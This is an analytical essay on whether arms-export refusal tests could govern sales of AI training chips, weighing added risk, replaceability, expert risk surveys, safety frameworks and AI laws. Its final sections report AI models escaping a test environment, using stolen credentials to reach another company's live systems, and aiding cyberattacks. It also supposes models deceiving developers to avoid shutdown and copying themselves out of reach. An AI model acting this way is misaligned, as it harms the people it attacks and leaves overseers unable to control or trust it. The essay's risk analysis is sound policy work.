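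Besides the risk of theft, the recipient may start using the weapons differently after delivery. In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, the political theorist James Christensen compares a state that gives rebels weapons with states that send them troops or jets. If the rebels start killing civilians, the other states can bring their forces home, but nobody can recall the rifles. Such a change is plausible, because when a regime punishes people more harshly for joining a revolt, the rebels have a reason to punish people who refuse to join. A risk estimate made on the day of the sale therefore has to cover whatever the recipient may do for as long as the weapons work. A supplier that rents out computing time is more like the state that sends jets, because it can stop providing access.

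### Undermining peace and security

Article 7(1)(a) concerns whether the arms "would contribute to or undermine peace and security", and it does not require a violation. Casey-Maslen and colleagues count the effects of the delivery itself as well as those of later use. A sale that foreseeably starts a regional arms race undermines peace even if the arms are never used. They also take "security" in its dictionary sense of not being exposed to danger, both within and between countries. An accident that killed millions would undermine security in that sense, whoever was at fault.

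The drafting history supports this route. In the July 2011 draft, the danger to peace had to come from how someone used the arms, but the final text dropped that condition. In the July 2012 draft, an overriding risk required refusal only if it involved serious violations or terrorism. The final treaty extended the duty to any of the negative consequences in the article's first paragraph, which include undermining peace and security.

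The commentary's demanding reading of "would" applies to undermining peace as well as to contributing to it. An official who thinks a training run has a 1% chance of killing everyone does not think it *would* kill everyone. So the ground that covers this kind of harm seems to require more certainty than the ground for violations.

One possible way around this is to define security as not being exposed to danger. A 1% chance of death would then already reduce a person's security, and if the estimate is right, that loss is certain even though the catastrophe is improbable. Similarly, a man who spins the cylinder of a partly loaded revolver, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger has endangered the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire.

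This is an inference from the commentary's definition, not an established reading. It needs a minimum level of danger, because every rifle exposes somebody to some risk. The official would also have to consider any security the project brings, since under the commentary's approach the state must refuse if the arms would undermine peace and security on balance. Even so, a clause about peace and security fits civilization-scale accidents better than a clause about violations does.

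### Added risk, total risk and equal shares

Once the official has settled on the event, the "risk" of a sale can still mean three different quantities. Total risk is the chance that the buyer's project ends in catastrophe. Added risk, which the threshold formula uses, is how much one supplier's decision changes that chance. A proportional share is one supplier's part of the total risk when it is divided among the suppliers.

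Suppose a project carries a total risk of 1% and draws on ten suppliers. If all ten are essential, a refusal by any of them stops the project, so each adds 1%. If the buyer could replace any of them immediately, each adds nothing. Under an equal-share rule, each is responsible for 0.1%.

| Case | Risk for each supplier | Sum over ten suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| All essential | 1% | 10% |
| Any one replaceable at once | 0% | 0% |
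| Equal shares | 0.1% | 1% |

Added risks need not add up to the project's real risk, because each measures how much that risk would fall if one supplier refused and the other nine did not. Only the equal shares add up to the real risk, but that does not make them the right measure of a refusal's effect. When all ten suppliers are essential, any of them can prevent the whole 1% by refusing, so a supplier that counted only 0.1% would undervalue its refusal tenfold.

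John Nolt made a similar calculation about climate change. He divided the expected harm from American emissions by the number of Americans, and concluded that the average American is responsible for the death or suffering of two future people. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, the philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland object that the total harm might be exactly the same if any one American emitted nothing.

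A buyer can also manipulate shares. If the law requires refusal at 0.05%, each of the ten suppliers must refuse, but a buyer who spreads the same order over a hundred firms cuts each share to 0.01%, below the limit. Under the threshold formula, a supplier could wrongly divide the risk by ten but still count the project's whole benefit. If it divides both by ten, the tenths cancel and it reaches the same answer as for the whole project.

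### "They could buy it elsewhere"

If a replaceable supplier adds no risk, it is not obvious why that supplier should refuse to sell. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this reasoning the inconsequence argument. In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought it from the United States. Others had defended arms sales to apartheid South Africa in the same way.

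Christensen points out that a seller who relies on this argument needs to know a lot about the market, including how much the buyer wants and when, what other suppliers can deliver and at what price, and whether their governments might refuse licences. Buyers also tend to choose a supplier for a reason, such as price or quality, so Christensen would presume that a sale makes a difference unless the particular facts show otherwise. An extra competitor may drive down the price and let the buyer afford more weapons. A government that sells also gives up any chance of persuading other governments to refuse.

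Even a small doubt about replacement matters when the harm is enormous. Suppose the million-life chip order is for a project with a 1% total risk, and the supplier is 99% sure that someone else would fill the order at once. Its added risk is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, which means 800,000 expected deaths. But the medical advances will almost certainly come anyway, so refusing gives up saving only 10,000 lives on average, rather than a million. This lowers the refusal threshold from 1.25 in 10,000 to 1.25 in a million. The added risk is just below the original threshold but eighty times the corrected one.

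A supplier that discounts the harm of a sale because a rival would sell anyway must discount the benefit in the same proportion, so replaceability doesn't change which is larger. The supplier's own profits and its workers' jobs are not discounted this way, because a rival's sale would not replace them. In this example, they would have to be worth about 790,000 lives to justify the sale.

The argument is much stronger when the replacement supplier would be worse. If a rival supplier skips inspections, refusing to supply can be dangerous, just as it can be when a rival developer is reckless. Christensen considers a similar defence of democracies that arm oppressive regimes so that Russia or China won't, and replies that the extra competition may still give the regime more or better weapons. That reply has less force against a supplier whose inspections work, though the supplier has to show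 that they do.

### Contributors who make no difference

Christensen discusses an example from Victor Tadros in which replacement is certain. A soldier who is about to kill a villager offers a traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but it is surely wrong for the traveller to accept. The example shows less about arms suppliers than it seems to, because the traveller would intend the death, while many arms sellers only foresee that someone may misuse their goods.

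Christensen answers that a sale can cause an "expressed harm". People living under an oppressive regime may reasonably take a foreign government's sale as a sign that the seller does not care what happens to them. The sale insults them even if another seller would have supplied the same weapons. This matters for tear gas in Hong Kong, but much less for a training run, because most of the people at risk will never hear of the order and the insult is small compared with a 1% chance of death.

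Barry and Øverland give an answer that applies better here. In their example, Robinson lives on a small island, and 51 people each shovel a load of garden waste into the surrounding lake until the water rises and he drowns. Forty loads would have been enough, so none of the 51 made a difference to whether he died. On their account, the strength of a person's reason not to shovel depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely that person is to belong to the set of people who actually bring it about. If the 51 shovel one after another, only the first forty drown Robinson. If they shovel at once, all of them contribute, each with about 78% of a load. A supplier whose chips run the fatal training is in the set, even if a rival was ready to replace it.

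This reason is weaker than the reason not to make the decisive contribution. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry 2019), a reply to critics, describes ten people who each put waste into a river, where five loads are enough to poison Sally downstream. Susan, one of the ten, may add her load if that will save two other people, but not if Sally would survive without it. The inconvenience of using the town dump does not excuse her. A fully replaceable supplier could therefore sell to save lives, but probably not just to make a little more money. However, such a supplier's sale will rarely save lives that a rival's sale would not.

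Anne Polkamp (2019), in *Individual contributions to collective harm*, doubts that membership of the set explains much. She argues that a group may act wrongly without each member acting wrongly, and that in a large group each contribution may be too small to matter. Barry replies that Sally is owed compensation, and that it would be unfair to make ten blameless people pay it. This reply is less persuasive for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate. Barry also argues that people may use force to stop the ten beforehand, and more force than they may use against innocent bystanders, which suggests that each of the ten is doing something wrong. Polkamp's worry about the size of contributions seems right for a firm that sells the project its desks, but is less convincing for a firm that sells it a tenth of its chips.

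### When replacement takes time

Few buyers can replace a major supplier immediately. Suppose a refusal delays the project by six months, and safety research during that time lowers its risk from 1% to 0.9%. Supplying the project without delay then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, or 8 million expected deaths, even though the project goes ahead either way.

A delay may have some value even if the risk stays the same. Polkamp accepts that it would be morally relevant if one person's waste made Robinson drown a few minutes earlier. By the same reasoning, delaying a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths by six months adds an expected 40 million years of life. But it also delays the project's benefits, so this argument supports refusal only if the project is expected to do more harm than good.

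### Suspecting a contribution

A supplier often will not know whether it is essential, replaceable or something in between. Barry has written about a similar uncertainty among people in rich countries, who may not know whether they have contributed to severe poverty elsewhere. Courts demand strong proof partly because holding the wrong person responsible is a serious matter. In *Applying the contribution principle*, Barry (2005) argues that a person's own moral decisions need a much lower standard of proof, and that someone who merely suspects they have contributed substantially to severe deprivation should try to address it. Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty* (2019) adds that affluent people should err towards paying too much, because paying too little would be the worse mistake.

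Canada's definition of substantial risk excludes mere suspicion. The two standards can coexist because Barry wants people to make an effort, while the Canadian test requires refusal. A supplier who suspects that its chips are essential to a dangerous project could start by asking the buyer who else supplies the project and what would happen if one supplier withdrew. Barry's preference for erring in one direction is also harder to defend for refusals. A rich person who pays too much loses money, but a supplier who wrongly refuses may deprive patients of a medicine.

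Montero (2008), in *Global deprivation—whose duties?*, objects that contributing to a harm creates a special responsibility only if the contributor breached a duty by doing so. Applying this condition to the supplier is circular, because the question is whether the supplier has a duty to refuse.

### Licensing one sale at a time

A refusal threshold applied to each sale separately can allow a large total risk to accumulate, as can a rule that ignores tiny probabilities. If officials refuse only sales with at least a 1% risk of catastrophe, they will approve 100 sales to different buyers that each carry an independent 0.1% risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

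The total depends heavily on whether the risks are independent, so an official cannot combine them without knowing where they come from. Thefts from separately guarded buildings may be close to independent, but failures of a shared training method are not. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the method all the buyers use is dangerous, and that if it is, each run has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each sale still carries a 0.1% risk, but 100 sales together carry a risk of only about 1%.

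Some export licences make it impossible to count the goods sold under them. According to Christensen, Britain's Open Individual Export Licences set no limit on quantity and leave no record of value. In July 2015 the government issued one covering exports of tear gas, CS grenades and other riot-control equipment to Hong Kong, where police fired thousands of rounds of tear gas during the 2019 protests. In June 2019 the government announced that it would license no more sales of crowd-control equipment, but it did not revoke the existing licences. As Christensen argues, a government cannot claim to know that its exports make no difference if it does not know how much it has allowed.

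A single buyer can also hide a large project by splitting its purchases into small orders. If a training run needs 100,000 chips, the buyer can order 10,000 from each of ten firms. Officials who assess each order separately will judge every one too small to be dangerous.

Barry and Øverland discuss an example from Shelly Kagan that suggests how a supplier should estimate the risk it adds. A butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has about a one-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average each purchase adds about one chicken to the butcher's orders. Similarly, if there is a one-in-ten chance that the 1% project could not go ahead without a particular supplier's order, that supplier adds a risk of 0.1%. This happens to match its equal share of the risk, but the supplier calculates it from what its refusal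 would change. Barry and Øverland caution that the chance of being decisive is sometimes far lower. Another delivery makes almost no difference to a buyer that already has twice the chips it needs.

Officials can avoid several of these problems by assessing the buyer's whole programme. They estimate the total risk once and apply the result to every supplier, so either all ten may sell or none may. The buyer gains nothing by splitting the order, and no supplier can justify a sale by pointing to the other nine. The nuclear suppliers' guidelines already work partly this way, because they require most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, not only the plant they are ordering. In the early talks on the Arms Trade Treaty, delegates also discussed whether a transfer would add to a "destabilizing accumulation" of arms, which officials cannot judge from a single order.

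A programme-wide assessment requires an authority that can see all the orders. If the suppliers are in different countries, their governments have to share information and respect each other's refusals. The EU's 2008 rules partly provide for this. If a member state wants to license a sale and another member has refused essentially the same one within the past three years, it must first consult that member, but it may still grant the licence.

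Assessing one programme at a time still misses the risk that builds up across programmes. To keep the combined risk of 100 independent projects below 1%, a government would have to hold each to about 0.01%. If it expected 1,000 projects, the limit for each would be about 0.001%, and it might have to turn down a careful buyer because of how many others had applied.

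## The tests applied to chips for frontier AI training

An official who assesses the buyer's whole programme still has to quantify the programme's risk. Experts have published many estimates of the danger from AI, but these estimates cover different harms and periods, and none concerns a single training run.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting world events. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts this chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both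 mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1% and 10%.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability of a worse outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. The audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a similar question, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

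For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated the kinds of AI risk they knew about, looking five years ahead. Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and the estimate for misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, fell from about 17% to 9%.

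These percentages are much higher than the forecasting panel's 1% for 2030, partly because the two studies define catastrophe differently. In the Delphi study, it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so an official who applied the 21.5% to the death of 8 billion people would be misusing it. Saeri and colleagues also point out that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not verified frequencies.

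Some of the people building AI give high estimates of the risk of catastrophe. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI, also cited there, reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

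An arms official would find such statements extraordinary. If a general said there was a 10–25% chance that the army's new rifles would lead to a massacre, no exporter could claim ignorance of the risk. But Amodei's estimate is about AI in general, not about what Anthropic would do with one more shipment of chips.

Experts continue to disagree about the risk even after discussing it at length. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes posing the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers do not settle the matter, because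 language models learn from what people write and so do not provide 241 independent opinions.

### Whether the estimates can guide a refusal

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not act on any of these numbers. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, but nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

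In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The 75th-percentile estimate among the experts was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among the superforecasters. Participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

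Track records would not help anyone decide which forecaster to believe, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Because such events almost never happen, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better, even under the more sensitive scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it.

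Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, and so is Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely. Numbers also let outsiders follow how opinion changes. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at about 70% by 11 February 2022. In the same period, an article in Foreign Policy said Russia probably would not invade, and one in Al Jazeera said it would not. Hickman adds that forecasters who are repeatedly right about the pace of AI progress probably understand something about it.

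That last test has not yet favored either group. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked participants' forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. This is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that anyone who does use the numbers should prefer the superforecasters'.

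Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an average of guesses is not evidence about how AI systems behave. But a licensing official still has to decide on the chip order. Supplying the chips makes sense only if the probability of catastrophic harm is low enough, so approving the order relies on a guess as much as refusing it does. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a respectable rule for governments, and most export law follows it, although the nuclear suppliers' guidelines reverse it.

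Their objection is also weaker when applied to a company, because they question the use of these forecasts in public policy but accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. A chipmaker does not have to justify its choice of customers to every reasonable citizen, although one that controlled most of the supply would have nearly as much power over AI development as a government.

### What AI developers would tolerate

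The buyer may not know how much risk it is willing to run. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI developers published safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

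No developer stated at what probability a catastrophe of a given size becomes unacceptable, though some defined the harm. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For deliberate misuse, xAI sets the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. It does not define a tolerance for losing control of its systems. Google DeepMind declines to set acceptance criteria for misaligned AI and calls its thresholds in that area exploratory.

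Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, also trains AI models, so it has its own risk framework. The framework defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, a more mathematical definition than most, but Stelling and colleagues found no sign that Nvidia had connected this formula to particular ways a disaster could happen.

Developers' reports on individual models also describe risk in words rather than numbers. In a pilot report on sabotage in October 2025, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its models' own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe. A chip supplier can't tell from that phrase whether to refuse the million-life order. The threshold for refusal is 1.25 in 10,000, and "very low" could describe a risk above it, such as 1 in 1,000, or below it, such as 1 in 10 million.

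Some proposals are more exact. Stelling and colleagues take their ideal from a 2025 paper by Campos and others, in which a developer states the greatest risk it will accept as a probability and a severity. The developer then chooses measurable warning signs and safeguards that should keep the risk below that level, and stops development if it cannot put the safeguards in place. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest limits on how much an AI system may increase the likelihood of a given harm. This is close to the added risk that a chip supplier needs to know. Because such increases are hard to estimate, they advise companies to use the limits mainly to choose capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and then to act on those thresholds. The AI Futures Project's cap of, say, 1% a month is much cruder,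 but an outsider can see what it allows.

### "Foreseeable and material risk"

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk from AI as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

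The last kind covers an accident by a lawful developer, which the arms tests do not easily cover. The required number of deaths is also low for a law about catastrophe. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of a similar event, an AI-driven incident with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050.

"Foreseeable" seems to exclude risks that nobody could have known about. "Material" is harder to interpret because SB 53 does not define it. It may only mean large enough to matter, but American securities law suggests a more useful meaning. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a company must tell investors about an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court read SB 53 the same way, a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction could be material even if a 1-in-1,000 chance of 51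 deaths was not. This reading rests only on an analogy, but it would bring the law close to the threshold formula.

But a material risk does not oblige anyone to stop. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a vague framework is hard to violate.

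The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have forbidden a developer to release a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. California's legislature had also passed a ban based on unreasonable risk, in SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Lawmakers in both states had approved a refusal test, but both states ended up with a duty to disclose.

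The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through the economy or society. The law presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and protect the model from theft. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

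A training run on the ordered chips would easily exceed both limits. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 of them reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about a month. The duties begin without anyone having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that developers can stay below a limit by building on an existing model, which may reduce the computation needed by up to a factor of ten, but a run of this size would still exceed both limits within a year.

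The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a real refusal test. Signatories agree to set criteria in advance for which systemic risks are acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet them. Loss of control is one of the risks they must consider. But each developer chooses its own criteria, so two companies with the same evidence can reach opposite decisions. None of these laws places a duty on chip suppliers. The Delphi experts would probably approve, since they gave the main responsibility for AI risks to developers and governments, and comparatively little to the firms that provide computing power.

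### American export rules

The United States regulates chip suppliers, mainly to keep powerful AI away from its adversaries. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that they may need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that someone will use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, on behalf of a party based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies even when the chips go to a cloud provider in a third country. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier that expected a lawful company to lose control of its model would not need a licence on this ground, even if it thought the loss almost certain.

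For chips going to China, the licensing test depends mostly on how powerful the chip is. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, and kept the presumption for more powerful ones. An exporter has to show, among other things, that American customers will still have enough chips, that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips, and that the buyer has adequate security procedures. The buyer may not use the chips for military purposes. The security condition could make theft of a finished model less likely, but no condition concerns the safety of the training run, so a laboratory with adequate security could qualify even if it trained models recklessly.

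In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to AI models that were already running. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a directive that required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

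The government was apparently concerned that users could carry out cyberattacks. An earlier preview of Anthropic's most advanced model had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The directive restricted users by nationality, so officials did not have to suspect that a particular user was dangerous. It also did not address accidents at the developer, since Anthropic could have gone on training a more powerful model in its own data centres while every foreign customer was cut off. But the episode shows how quickly a supplier can withdraw access to a running model, which it cannot do with chips already in the buyer's building.

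*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025) would keep that focus on adversaries and terrorists. It compares AI chips to uranium and argues that governments should know where the most powerful chips are. But it also warns that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, and that rivals may sabotage a project they fear, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres. A large chip sale could therefore undermine peace, in the sense of Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty, before the buyer has trained a model.

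A licensing rule could cover accidents if it made safety a condition of getting chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only developers who accept government oversight should be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. They would have to submit a risk assessment before the run and might eventually need a regulator's approval. Countries without an internationally certified system of this kind could not import the chips. Belfield thinks this could work because few firms make the equipment. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Under this scheme, the licensing official would ask whether a regulator had judged the run acceptably safe, and the regulator would still have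 to decide what level of safety is acceptable.

### The 100,000-chip order under each test

Suppose the buyer is a lawful private company in an allied country with no military customers. The feared harm is that the company accidentally loses control of its system and all 8 billion people die. The expected benefit is a million lives saved. The added risk is the risk that remains after any precautions. The table shows whether each test would require refusal at three levels of added risk. "No" means the supplier could go ahead under that test.

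| Test | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk, as written | No | No | No |
| Clear risk, extended to accidents | Yes, if the evidence is good | No | No |
| Overriding risk, fixed threshold of one half | No | No | No |
| Overriding risk, balancing reading | Yes | Yes | No |
| Substantial risk (Canada), extended to accidents | Probably not | No | No |
| Presumption of refusal, if the chips are on the list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
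| Kalkar standard (danger excluded for practical purposes) | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | No |
| US policy of May 2025 | No | No | No |

Both readings of overriding risk assume that an accident can count as undermining peace and security. The table applies the earlier two-number rule to the extended version of clear risk, so an official must be 90% confident that the probability is at least 2%. The American rule on chips for China does not apply to this buyer, and its test does not depend on the probability.

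The expected number of deaths is 800 million in the first column, 8 million in the second and 800 in the third. Yet in six of the ten rows, the answer is the same in all three columns. The EU AI Act and the state laws impose duties on the developer in every column, but these duties neither depend on the official's estimate nor stop the sale. Only the balancing reading and the Kalkar standard distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10 million.

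The definition of the harm matters most for the tests as written. If the same 10% risk came from a plan by the buyer's government to use the model for mass killing, the clear-risk test would apply without being extended, and it would require refusal if the estimate were well founded.

Under the balancing reading, the benefit matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. If the chips would save a billion lives instead of a million, the threshold rises to 12.5%, and the supplier may go ahead even if that probability is 1 in 10. If the probability is 1 in 10 million, the risk from the order that would save a million lives is slightly too low to justify even the background check in the earlier table of precautions. An official who also counted 10¹⁷ future people would refuse the order in all three columns.

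The presumption of refusal, by contrast, blocks the sale whatever the estimated probability of catastrophe. This is attractive when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. But if the probability is 1 in 10 million, blocking the sale would result in a million deaths to avoid 800 expected deaths.

### From a survey to a single order

None of the surveys estimates the risk added by a single order, so the official has to derive it. Suppose 100 training runs of this size take place this century and contribute equally to the risk of extinction, and suppose refusing the chips would prevent one of them. If the total risk is 3%, the median estimate among AI experts in the 2022 tournament, each run adds a risk of 3 in 10,000, which is above the refusal threshold of 1.25 in 10,000. If the total is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, each run adds 0.38 in 10,000, and the supplier does not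 have to refuse.

On these assumptions, the official should refuse whenever the total risk is above 1.25%, and well-informed people disagree about whether it is. They disagree less about lesser precautions. Even at 0.12%, the sceptics' figure in the adversarial collaboration, each run carries a risk of 1.2 in 100,000. With the costs assumed earlier, that is enough to require an independent audit and delivery in stages. A supplier could therefore insist on both without deciding whether the sceptics are right. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. These precautions might qualify, although Narayanan and Kapoor would also want them to be worthwhile if the risk is negligible.

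The number of runs is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If there were 10,000 runs, the experts' 3% would justify only the audit and the background check, and the sceptics' 0.12% would justify nothing. Dividing the danger equally among runs is also unrealistic, because most of it probably comes from the few that produce the most capable systems. A buyer planning the largest run in the world should therefore get much more than an average share.

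Replaceability makes less difference to the decision on refusal, because it reduces the added risk and the forgone benefit in the same proportion.

### Findings that could make the risk clear

New evidence could bring the two sides closer together, but there is a limit to how far one finding can move anybody. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will soon shut down the American power grid for a day. Hickman uses this example and has the sceptic's estimate rise to one in 1,000 after the attack. That is too far. The cases in which both the attack and the catastrophe happen cannot outnumber all the cases in which the catastrophe happens, so

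probability after the finding ≤ probability before it ÷ probability of the finding.

The sceptic's estimate can rise no higher than 1 in 10,000. By the same rule, someone who starts at 1 in 10 million could reach the refusal threshold of 1.25 in 10,000 only after a finding they had thought less than 1 in 1,250 likely, or a series of findings they had thought that unlikely to occur together. An official can apply this rule before the findings arrive by asking each expert which results would astonish them and how likely they think each one is.

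Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how well AI models carried out a realistic simulated attack on a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It completed a similar 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

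In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped what it believed was an isolated test environment. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown weakness and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

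A record of cyberattacks now exists, so an official could apply an ordinary clear-risk test to a buyer whose models are poorly guarded. The same incidents are much weaker evidence of extinction risk. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular description of the OpenAI models as having gone rogue. They argue that the models followed instructions to find routes through a computer system, and that people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. The incidents therefore give little reason to change the estimate of anyone who thinks a catastrophe requires an AI system with hostile aims of its own. They matter more to those who think careless containment of a powerful enough system would be sufficient, because a leading developer contained its models badly.

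Some findings would be more alarming. A model might deceive its developer outside any test to avoid being shut down, or copy itself to computers its developer did not control and keep running there. Independent testers might show that a model could plan and carry out a biological attack with almost no human help. Each would be evidence for a step toward catastrophe that is still largely hypothetical, and several together would make it hard to keep calling the harm speculative.

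Findings about the buyer can matter even more for a single order. Stolen model files, a failed audit or a broken promise in the buyer's safety framework would raise the risk of that sale much more than the risk of AI in general. Tests of a model can also be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or similar weapon. An official who learned only that a developer could not rule out a danger would probably still grant the licence under a clear-risk test, but would have a reason to refuse it under the nuclear suppliers' rule.

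The disclosure laws could help supply this kind of evidence. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California, usually within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The state is due to publish only anonymous summaries, so a chip supplier could not tell which of its customers was involved. The supplier could, however, require customers to share copies of their reports as a condition of sale, and withhold the next batch of chips until it had read them.
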